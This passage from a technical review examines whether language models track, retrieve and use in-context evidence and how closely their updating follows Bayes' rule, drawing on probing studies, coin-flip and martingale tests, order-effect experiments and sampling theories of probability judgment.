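| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single 1 is more likely to be the fixed 1 than the random digit, because the random digit is 1 only half the time. A second 1 must be the random digit, so a 0 follows.

In a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the correct beliefs, and the same fractal appeared. It disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, so the map had not simply imposed the pattern. A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's vectors matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model therefore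 kept information that was useful only for later predictions. However, that information was spread over several layers, and not all of it reached the last one.

Models that play board games also seem to track the whole position. Tang and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which probes could read the state of the board from a model trained on synthetic games of Othello, and similar work on chess. These findings can be reconciled with the box results. The legal moves depend on the board, so a model that predicts moves needs the state of the board at every turn. In the box texts, hardly any token before the question depends on the full contents of all seven boxes.

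Text that looks more natural gives weaker results. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it at each token in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on these documents, partly learned to track the active direction. A probe on its activations identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knows the process fully. But a model trained on documents in which the direction jumped at random reached 52% on the same test, so most of the first model's success comes from recognising the current direction and little from knowing how it tends to change. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports what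 it calls preliminary evidence of belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model.

Models can also summarise evidence in their context without special training. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the curve, and probes could identify the curve's average from the activations with up to 99% accuracy. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predictions moved quickly to the new average. They also became more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to return to the right width.

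A summary that is available at every token need not come from updating the previous one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. At every token, the model's activations contained a close estimate of the number of characters since the last line break (R² = 0.985 for a linear probe). Replacing this estimate with the one for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

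The model works out this count again at each token by looking back, rather than adding the length of each new word to a stored total. Several heads attend to the last line break and jointly estimate how many tokens have passed since then. They in effect multiply that number by the average length of a token, about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short ones. Heads in the next layer refine the result. The model thus has a running count that it produces by looking back, so a running picture and a look-up aren't mutually exclusive for quantities like this.

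### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used two tasks from *Lost in the Middle* to test whether models that answer wrongly have still located the evidence, which the researchers describe as knowing but not telling. Each context contained either 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 documents, and only one pair or document was relevant. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe on the vector at the last token to predict the position of the relevant item. For the identifiers, the best layer's probe was almost perfect wherever the item was, even when the model's answer was wrong. For the documents, too, the best probe was always more accurate than the model.

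The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the probe only has to pick one of 100 positions, whereas the model has to reproduce a random identifier of 32 digits and letters, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might encode where something is and still be unable to integrate it into an answer. They also found that models answered less accurately when the probe could read the position only in later layers. Late retrieval may leave too few layers to use the information, but the finding is only a correlation.

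Newer studies have found similar gaps on other tasks. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes could read how many times a letter occurred in a word whether or not the model answered correctly. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tested whether models recognize parallel rhetorical structures, using a ranking score with a maximum of 1. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.93 through a probe but only 0.18 when asked, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored about 0.9 when asked. Stronger models may be better at using what they encode, at least on this task.

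Asking a model can also be more accurate than probing it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used both methods to predict which ingredients a model would avoid in recipes. Asking the model was 87.8% accurate, the best probe about 84%, and the baseline 77.4%. Probes and questions measure different things, and probes have the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) makes a similar point about its own probes, which detect which words a speaker stressed.

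Shalev Merin showed directly that a model can encode a fact in a place where it has no effect. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country a given city is in, without naming the country. Replacing the part of the activations that represented the country at the end of the city's name usually changed the answer to the new country's capital. At a later token, a probe could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from the twelfth layer on, but replacing even the whole vector there did not change the answer, because the model had already used the country elsewhere.

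### Encoded, retrieved and used

"The model found the amendment" could therefore mean three things. If a probe can read "thirty" from the activations on page 97, the model has *encoded* the period there, as it would for almost any text it processes. If a head at the end of the prompt brings that information forward, the model has *retrieved* it. The model has *used* the information only if changing it would change the answer. A model could retrieve both "ninety" from clause 14 and "thirty" from the amendment and then answer "ninety", in which case it encoded and retrieved the amendment, but the amendment did not determine the answer.

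It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. Nearly all of the mechanisms above were found in open models with at most 72 billion parameters, usually answering without reasoning text, and many experiments used artificial sentences. Other transformers probably also look back when information is needed, since attention works the same way in all of them and later positions can always access the original text. Retrieval heads and binding also appeared in several model families. Particular errors are less likely to carry over. Llama-3.1-70B had about half CodeLlama's error rate on the hat and the pill and almost none of its trouble with the peach.

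Some newer models also have parts that older ones lack, such as the recurrent layers in Qwen 3.6 27B. These layers have to carry some kind of running summary, although none of these studies tested whether it contains anything like the contents of seven boxes. A model that writes reasoning text can also keep a running picture in words. The leading closed models still failed on long sequences of swaps in StateBench, as one would expect if they had no reliable running record, but we can't tell from their answers alone how they reached them.

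## Do models weigh evidence as probability theory requires?

A model can retrieve every relevant passage and still give some too much weight and others too little. When a claim is uncertain, Bayes' rule gives the correct weights. Researchers disagree about how closely language models follow the rule, partly because their studies test different consequences of it.

### Bayes' rule in odds and log-odds

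The rule starts from the *prior odds*, the odds of a claim before the new evidence. It multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the claim were true as if it were false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For several pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios LR₁, LR₂ and so on,

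log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

provided that the pieces are independent once we know whether the claim is true.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about whether a notice letter went out on time, and the odds start even. The file contains three pieces of evidence. The table gives the weight of each in *decibans* (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

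| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Weight (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Postal receipt | 4 | +6 |
| Neighbour's statement | 2 | +3 |
| Diary entry | 1/2 | −3 |
| All three | 4 | +6 |

The final odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, whatever the order of the evidence. In the table's order, the odds start even and become 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, then 4 to 1 again. If the diary comes first, they become 1 to 2, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 1.

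Suppose a model gives the first piece of evidence it reads only half its proper weight. If the receipt comes first, it adds 3 dB instead of 6, and the final odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If the diary comes first, the final odds are 5.7 to 1, or 85%.

A model can also answer wrongly because it started with a bad prior, even if it updated perfectly on the evidence. To test the updating separately, *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its probabilities before and after it receives the evidence. The paper then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the updated probabilities should be, given the model's prior, and compares them with the ones the model gave.

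### Learning from examples as inference

Much of the case that models follow Bayes' rule concerns *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden *concept* that the examples share, then predicts what would come next under that concept:

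P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. Suppose a prompt pairs "cat" with "gato" and "dog" with "perro", then asks for "window". The first pair fits both Spanish and Portuguese, but the second fits only Spanish, so the model should answer "ventana" and not the Portuguese "janela".

This explanation assumes that one concept runs through each long training document. A model that can infer the concept predicts the rest of the document better, so training rewards the same kind of inference that a prompt with examples later requires. The proof also assumes that the documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than real text. The researchers built a small artificial dataset of this kind, and both transformers and an older type of recurrent network trained on it learned to use examples in the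 prompt. However, the order of the examples affected the results, and the models sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

Transformers can do much better than this when they are trained only on the inference task being tested. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave small transformers problems with a known correct posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. Some problems required the model to rule out hypotheses as evidence accumulated, and others required it to track a changing hidden state. The transformers matched the correct posteriors to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Networks of the same size without attention did worse by orders of magnitude. The architecture therefore allows almost exact updating on small problems, but a model trained on ordinary text may not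 have learned to do it.

### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested how well open models with up to 12 billion parameters predicted flips of biased coins. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Showing models example flips helped more. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias. The researchers concluded that the errors come mainly from poor priors, not faulty updates.

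Their results on older evidence fit this conclusion less well. A simple Bayesian observer keeps two counts, *h* for heads and *t* for tails, adds 1 to the matching count after each flip, and predicts heads with probability h/(h + t). The starting values represent the prior. The researchers compared this observer with models on a sequence in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the last 50. The models' predictions matched the observer's much better when it multiplied both counts by a number γ before adding each new flip.

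With γ = 1, all flips count equally. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.88, a flip ten places back has 28% of the weight of the latest one, and however long the sequence, its total weight never exceeds about eight times that of the latest flip. This discount, which Gupta and colleagues call slight, would waste most of the evidence if the coin's bias were fixed. But the bias did change here, and an observer who allowed for that would also favour recent flips, so the discount may not be a mistake.

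### Sudden shifts as examples accumulate

Bayes' rule can also explain why a model's behaviour sometimes changes abruptly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a character with traits such as psychopathy or narcissism. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. As the number of answers increased, this probability barely changed at first, then rose quickly and levelled off.

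Steady updating produces this kind of curve. Suppose the odds that the model should play the character start at 1 to 1,000, and each example doubles them. The probability is 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen, even though every example adds the same 3 dB of evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. In the formula, the evidence from *N* examples is proportional to N^(1−α), where α is above zero, so each example adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, going from 16 to 64 examples would double the evidence instead of quadrupling it. This is too little if the examples are independent, but it could be reasonable if they largely repeat each other. The good fit doesn't show which is the case, because the researchers fitted the formula to the model's behaviour and did not work out how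 much each example should count.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, answered no. They tested whether a model's predictions change when it first makes up more data. Invented data contain no new information, so on average they should make no difference. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. If z₁, …, zₙ are the observations so far, then for every k ≥ 1,

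P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

Suppose 6 of the first 10 patients in a drug trial recover. An observer who started with no preference among recovery rates gives the next patient a 7/12 chance, or 58.3%. If the observer imagines that this patient recovers, the chance for the one after rises to 8/13. If the imagined patient doesn't recover, it falls to 7/13. The average, weighted by how likely each case is, is

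(7/12 × 8/13) + (5/12 × 7/13) = 7/12

which is where the observer started. A model that went to 70% after an imagined recovery and 50% after an imagined failure would average 61.7%. It would have become more optimistic about the drug without any new evidence.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted in longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

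These violations show that the models were not doing exact Bayesian inference under the assumption that order is irrelevant, but they don't rule out Bayesian inference under a different assumption. A model that allows for the recovery rate to change during the trial could follow probability theory and still predict different rates for patient 11 and patient 100. Those predictions would be wrong for a trial whose design makes order irrelevant, but the error would come from the model's assumption about the trial rather than from how it updates on evidence.

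### Order and conflicting evidence

More recent tests have used realistic evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), models judge hypotheses in biology, such as whether a drug makes a particular gene more active in one type of cancer cell. They receive up to 16 related experimental results, and the researchers compare the log-odds of each model's answer before and after each result.

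The researchers tested whether these updates were the right size by checking how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the comparison as a slope, where 1 is correct and a lower slope means the model overreacts. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a result that takes a model from even odds to 4 to 1 should only have taken it to 2 to 1. All the models had slopes below 1. The slope for Qwen3-30B without reasoning text was 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less.

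To test for order effects, the researchers placed one strong supporting result 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th among nine neutral ones. In another test, they copied a supporting result and reversed the effect in the copy. They gave the models each version alone and then both together, to see whether the weights the models gave the two versions added up as probability theory requires.

| Model | Extra weight when the result comes first (dB) | Error when combining opposite results (dB) |
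|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning text | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning text | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

An error of 7.54 dB multiplies or divides the odds by 5.7, and an error of 1.55 dB by 1.4. The order effects are much smaller. At even odds, Claude's −0.27 dB shifts the probability by about 1.5 percentage points, and GPT's result is indistinguishable from zero. But the order test moved only one informative result among neutral ones, so strong competing results might produce larger effects. The combination test also assumes that the two results are independent, but if the same experiment seems to give opposite results, it may be reasonable to trust both less.

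A model can update consistently and still give inaccurate probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at combining opposite results, but the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.288, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided records of historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into pieces of evidence and revealed them to models in three rounds, with the most incriminating evidence either first or last. All the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted more often when that evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

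Only the final round tests order invariance, because until then the two groups have received different evidence. After one round, GPT-5 with Bayesian instructions convicted in 87% of cases with the strongest evidence first and 22% with it last, but Bayes' rule would also produce a large gap at that point. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the pattern over all three rounds that the models violate order invariance.

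They also found that convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. That is correct if the later evidence points to innocence, but if it points weakly to guilt, convictions should rise slightly. A model would make the mistake of lowering them if it averaged the evidence instead of adding it, since pieces worth 6 dB and 1 dB add up to 7 dB but average only 3.5 dB. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models, like many people, discount later evidence that conflicts with an early commitment. That might explain why the order affects the verdict, but it can't explain the sharp fall, because discounting the later evidence should make the fall smaller.

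### How much evidence stands behind an answer

Two observers can both think that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, one after 2 tosses and the other after 40. Another toss should change the first observer's estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore distinguish the *content* of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its *weight*, which is how many observations the prediction is worth. If every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the outset, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses, the next toss should land heads with probability

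p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One more head raises this from 0.50 to 0.60 after 2 tosses, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 after 40.

To measure the weight, the researchers gave models some tosses, added *m* new ones, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the proportion of heads in the old tosses (*a*) and in the new ones (*S*). The weight is

w = m × a / S

For a Bayesian observer, this weight equals the number of old tosses. The researchers gave the models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the totals, which is equivalent evidence. They then asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, or how likely heads was on the next one. The table shows the weights, which should all be 64, for five of the nine open models they tested, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

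| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

If 32 of the first 64 tosses are heads, followed by 4 of the next 16, the estimated probability of heads should fall from 0.50 to 0.45. A model that gave the first 64 tosses the weight of only 20 would estimate 0.39, and one that gave them the weight of 151 would estimate 0.48. Both kinds of error persist in the largest models.

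Li and colleagues propose that models reconstruct the weight of the evidence behind an answer by rereading the text each time, rather than keeping a count, so the form of the text and the wording of the question affect the result. This fits the evidence that models often look things up when asked instead of keeping a running record. It would also explain why writing out the counts helps. When three of the models did this in their reasoning text, 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in both forms.

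The researchers also changed the beliefs of two 8-billion-parameter models by adding a vector to their activations, so no text in the context supported the change. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not.

Among the closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the record and the summary each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record. The researchers couldn't turn off Claude's reasoning, so Claude may have counted the tosses first.

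Software that replaces a long conversation with a summary could therefore leave a model's current answer unchanged but make that answer too easy or too hard to change later.

### Bayesian on average

A model's predictions can be close to Bayesian overall even if it breaks Bayes' rule in individual cases. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, make this precise by measuring how many extra bits a model's predictions cost compared with correct ones. If the correct probabilities are *b* and the model's are *q*, the cost is

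Σ b log₂(b/q)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. When the order of the evidence carries no information, they prove that

average cost of one order = cost of the averaged prediction + extra cost of using only one order

Suppose the correct answer to the question about the letter is 80%, and a model gives 70% with the evidence in one order and 90% in another. The average of the two answers is 80%, so it has no excess log loss. The separate answers have excess losses of 0.037 and 0.064 bits, an average of 0.051 bits, all of it due to the order.

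The researchers had two Qwen2.5 models predict the next symbol in random sequences after seeing 256 symbols. With two possible symbols, and after a small adjustment that keeps any probability from being close to zero, the error was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. Predicting 58% when the correct probability is 50% is an error of about 0.02 bits. The models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially in short sequences. After one coin flip that lands heads, the observed frequency of heads is 100%, but a Bayesian with the researchers' prior would predict a 75% chance of heads.

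A low average penalty only loosely limits how much the order can matter. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound under which a penalty of 0.020 bits still allows the predictions for two random orders to differ by about 17 percentage points (root mean square). Such a model could do well in the coin-flip study and fail the martingale test. Someone who gives it a single file in a single order could not tell from the answer how much the order had affected it.

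If the order of the evidence is arbitrary, one can ask the question several times with different orders and average the answers. This may not remove the whole error. The model that gives half weight to the first piece of evidence answers 67%, 74% or 85%, depending on which of the three pieces comes first, and its average over all orders is 75% instead of the correct 80%. Averaging also can't correct a model that overreacts to every piece of evidence, and it would make answers worse where the order matters, as when an amendment replaces an earlier clause.

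### Does Bayesian training remove the errors?

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, price and number of stops, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would keep a probability for every combination of preferences and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

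The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. One was trained on the ideal reasoner's recommendations, including those that turned out to be wrong, and the other on the flights that users preferred. The first agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly affect either trained model, so training can make a model insensitive to the order of evidence, at least on this task.

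The Bayesian-trained model still disagreed with the ideal reasoner 16% of the time. To find out why, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read the model's beliefs about the user's preferences and calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making good use of its beliefs, and most of the remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs (or from the probes misreading them). For the other trained model, the same calculation raised agreement from 69% to 78%. The researchers conclude that the Bayesian-trained model is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

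Igoe and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-30B on actual outcomes in biology, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). On average, a model minimises this penalty by stating its true degree of belief. When the model answered without reasoning text, training raised its slope from 0.13 to 0.89, so its updates were nearly the right size, and reduced its error in combining opposite results from 7.54 dB to 0.94 dB. The trained model still gave slightly more weight to the result that came first.

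Another version gave its probability through a numerical output instead of writing it as text. It made the most accurate predictions of all the models, but its slope was only 0.41 and its error in combining opposite results was 4.16 dB. It also had the largest order effect, at 1.01 dB. Training for accurate predictions can therefore leave large errors in how a model combines evidence. When trained on two of the three areas of biology and tested on the third, this version kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in how well its probabilities matched actual frequencies, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones.

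## Can sampling explain why models use only part of the evidence?

A model that gives every piece of evidence too little weight can produce the same average answer as one that uses only a few pieces. Psychologists face a similar puzzle with people, whose probability judgments often break the rules of probability theory. One proposed explanation is that the mind draws a small random sample instead of doing a calculation that would take too long. Some researchers have applied this idea to language models.

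### Deciding from very few samples

Applying Bayes' rule exactly requires a probability for every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses can be enormous. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out that there are over 3 million possible causal structures for six variables and over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. Statisticians often avoid considering every hypothesis by *sampling*. They draw hypotheses at random, each with a chance equal to its probability given the evidence, and base their conclusions on the draws.

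People seem to use very few samples, while statisticians may use thousands. In one study, participants estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Their median answer was close to the correct Bayesian one, but individual answers varied about as much as single draws from the distribution of possible baking times.

Vul and colleagues calculated how much this costs. Suppose the evidence gives one of two options a probability *p* of being correct, where *p* is above one half. Someone who does the full calculation picks that option and is right with probability *p*. Someone who draws a single sample is right with probability

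p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose the more likely of two options is correct with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.7, choosing from a single sample is right 58% of the time, while always choosing the more likely option is right 70% of the time. If all values of *p* from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, the averages are 67% and 75%. A coin toss is right 50% of the time, so a single sample provides two-thirds of the possible gain. Further samples help less and take more time. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, and acting on a choice takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample, the best policy is to draw one sample and go on to the next decision.

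### Sampling hypotheses and sampling evidence

The samples in this calculation are hypotheses, not pieces of evidence. If ten reports together give a claim a probability of 94%, someone who draws one hypothesis will call the claim true 94% of the time. All ten reports still affect the answer because they determine how likely each hypothesis is to be drawn. Partial conditioning would mean calculating the probability from only some of the reports.

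A *particle filter* keeps a small set of hypotheses, called particles, and updates it as evidence arrives. After each report, it reweights the particles and samples a new set in proportion to the weights. Suppose two of four particles represent a claim being true and two represent it being false. After a report that favours the claim by 2 to 1, each new particle has a two-thirds chance of being "true", so there is a 20% chance that all four are. If that happens, later reports can't change the filter's answer unless it has some way of adding new hypotheses. A particle filter therefore processes every report, but when it has few particles, the early reports can determine its answer.

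*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) describes a program of this kind in which a language model proposes the hypotheses. With one particle, the program keeps a single hypothesis and prompts the model to update it as results come in. The particle filter is part of the surrounding program, so its use does not show that a language model samples hypotheses internally.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people estimate the probability of an event by remembering or imagining a few instances. If the event occurs in *S* of *N* instances, the estimate is

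(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β represents a general expectation about probabilities that people have before they draw any samples. The larger β is, the more it pulls estimates towards one half.

Their example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. Suppose a person remembers one throw, which hit a coconut and knocked it off its stick. If β is 1, the estimated probability of a hit is 2/3. The estimate is also 2/3 for a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 1/3 for a hit that doesn't. These estimates are incoherent, because the last two should add up to the first, but they are more sensible than the raw frequencies, which would imply that every throw succeeds.

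Remembered throws are evidence, unlike imagined ones, so a person who has made twenty throws and judges from the three that come to mind is using only part of the evidence. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei proposed something like this in 2008 to explain predictions such as the baking times. In their model, each person can access only a sample of past instances, and two per person were enough to account for the data.

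Of these ideas, only the sampling of remembered evidence literally involves conditioning on only part of the evidence. The equivalent claim about a language model is that each answer uses a few passages chosen at random from the context.

### Incoherent judgments in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked about each event and several combinations in separate prompts, then checked whether the answers satisfied identities such as

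P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models broke these identities much as people do. The sum was close to zero on average when an identity had equal numbers of plus and minus terms, and it grew as the plus terms outnumbered the minus terms by a wider margin.

The Bayesian Sampler predicts this pattern. If a person's underlying probability for an event is *p*, the average estimate is

p × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

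The second part is the same for every event, so it cancels only when there are as many plus terms as minus terms. With ten samples and a β of 1, the sum in the identity above should average 1/12, or about 0.08.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a *temperature* of 1, the setting at which the program draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model computes. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. A plot of variance against average therefore had the shape of an inverted U, as it does for people. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this too, because the variance of its estimates is

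N × p(1 − p) / (N + 2β)²

The larger models were more coherent and varied less, as one would expect if they used more samples.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the Bayesian Sampler explains these results but acknowledge that another theory fits them equally well. In that theory, people count remembered instances but misread each one with probability *d*. Their average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which equals the Bayesian Sampler's if d = β/(N + 2β). The inverted U is also weak evidence for either theory, because answers that average close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

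The proposed link between the Bayesian Sampler and language models is also loose. Zhu and Griffiths show that, under certain assumptions, next-token prediction is equivalent to averaging over possible values of an event's probability, but this derivation does not identify anything in a language model that draws *N* samples.

Newer models may also be more coherent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's broke rules of probability, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

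### A test with ten reports

Suppose a context contains ten independent reports about a claim that starts at even odds. Seven reports support the claim, each doubling its odds, and three oppose it, each halving them. The odds should end up at 2⁷/2³, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%.

A model that used three reports at random would give one of four answers.

| Reports used | Chance | Answer |
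|---|---|---|
| Three for | 29.2% | 89% |
| Two for, one against | 52.5% | 67% |
| One for, two against | 17.5% | 33% |
| Three against | 0.8% | 11% |

These answers average 67%. A model that used all ten reports but gave each a quarter of its proper weight on the log-odds scale would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 16, and answer 67% every time. So we can't tell from the average whether the model left out evidence or gave all of it too little weight. A model that used the same three reports every time would also answer 67% if two of them supported the claim.

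One can tell these models apart by repeating the question and changing one report at a time. The last row of this table shows what happens if one supporting report becomes an opposing one.

| | Random three | All ten at quarter weight | Same three every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Variation between runs | 11% to 89% | None | None |
| Answer after one report changes sides | 59% on average | 59% | 33% if the model uses that report, otherwise 67% |

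The average stays the same for the first two models after the change, so one has to look at the spread of their answers. In the third model, unlike the second, three reports have their full effect and the other seven have none.

The first two models differ more clearly when one report is very strong. Suppose one of the supporting reports favours the claim by 1,000 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. A model that gives every report a quarter of its full weight answers 90% every time. A model that uses three random reports misses the strong one in 70% of runs and answers above 99% in the other 30%, so its average answer is 75%.

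The test has to elicit a probability, because yes-or-no answers would not distinguish the two models. If the question is whether the claim is true, and the program samples "yes" or "no" from the model's probabilities, both models will output "yes" in about 67% of runs.

Leaving out evidence also can't explain some errors seen in other tests. Using fewer reports makes the average answer less extreme, but some models react far too strongly to a single experimental result. Others treat a summary of 64 coin tosses as though it were worth more than 100 tosses.

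### Where a model could draw a sample

In a standard transformer, attention takes a weighted average over all the positions it can access, so the forward pass doesn't pick passages at random. Given the same context, the model produces the same next-token probabilities each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. Randomness enters afterwards, when the program samples a token from these probabilities. If the model answers immediately, sampling can change the answer but not which passages the forward pass used.

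Part of the ten-report test therefore doesn't require repeated runs. If the next-token probabilities are available, one forward pass gives the whole distribution of immediate answers. A wide distribution would not mean that the model had drawn evidence at random, because a single computation produced the whole distribution.

Reasoning text is different, because each sampled token becomes part of the context. A model might write about three of the ten reports in one run and a different three in another, then answer from what it has written. It would then be literally sampling the evidence. This is plausible, since some models count items from their own lists instead of returning to the original text. One could check this by recording which reports each run mentions and testing whether the answer follows from those reports alone. The unmentioned reports might still affect the answer, because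 the model can still attend to them.

A model could also select passages deterministically but based on irrelevant details. It might use three reports when the question begins "How likely is it" and three others when it begins "Estimate the probability". Its answers would then appear random to someone who kept rewording the question, even though repeating the same wording would always produce the same answer.

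Some models' answers vary very little from run to run. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Kamath, Madathil and colleagues asked eight reasoning models to judge 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that crops perished after a drought. They asked each question 30 times, and the answers almost never varied as much as those of 25 to 30 people. In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same answer every time. Raising the temperature often made models produce endless random tokens before their answers became as varied as people's. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation between runs of one model as noise around a single fixed judgment.

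Differences between people don't show how much one person's answers would vary, so these results don't directly compare two samplers. But they limit how small a language model's sample could be. At a probability near one half, repeated answers based on ten samples and a β of 1 would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A standard deviation of 2 points would require about 600 samples.

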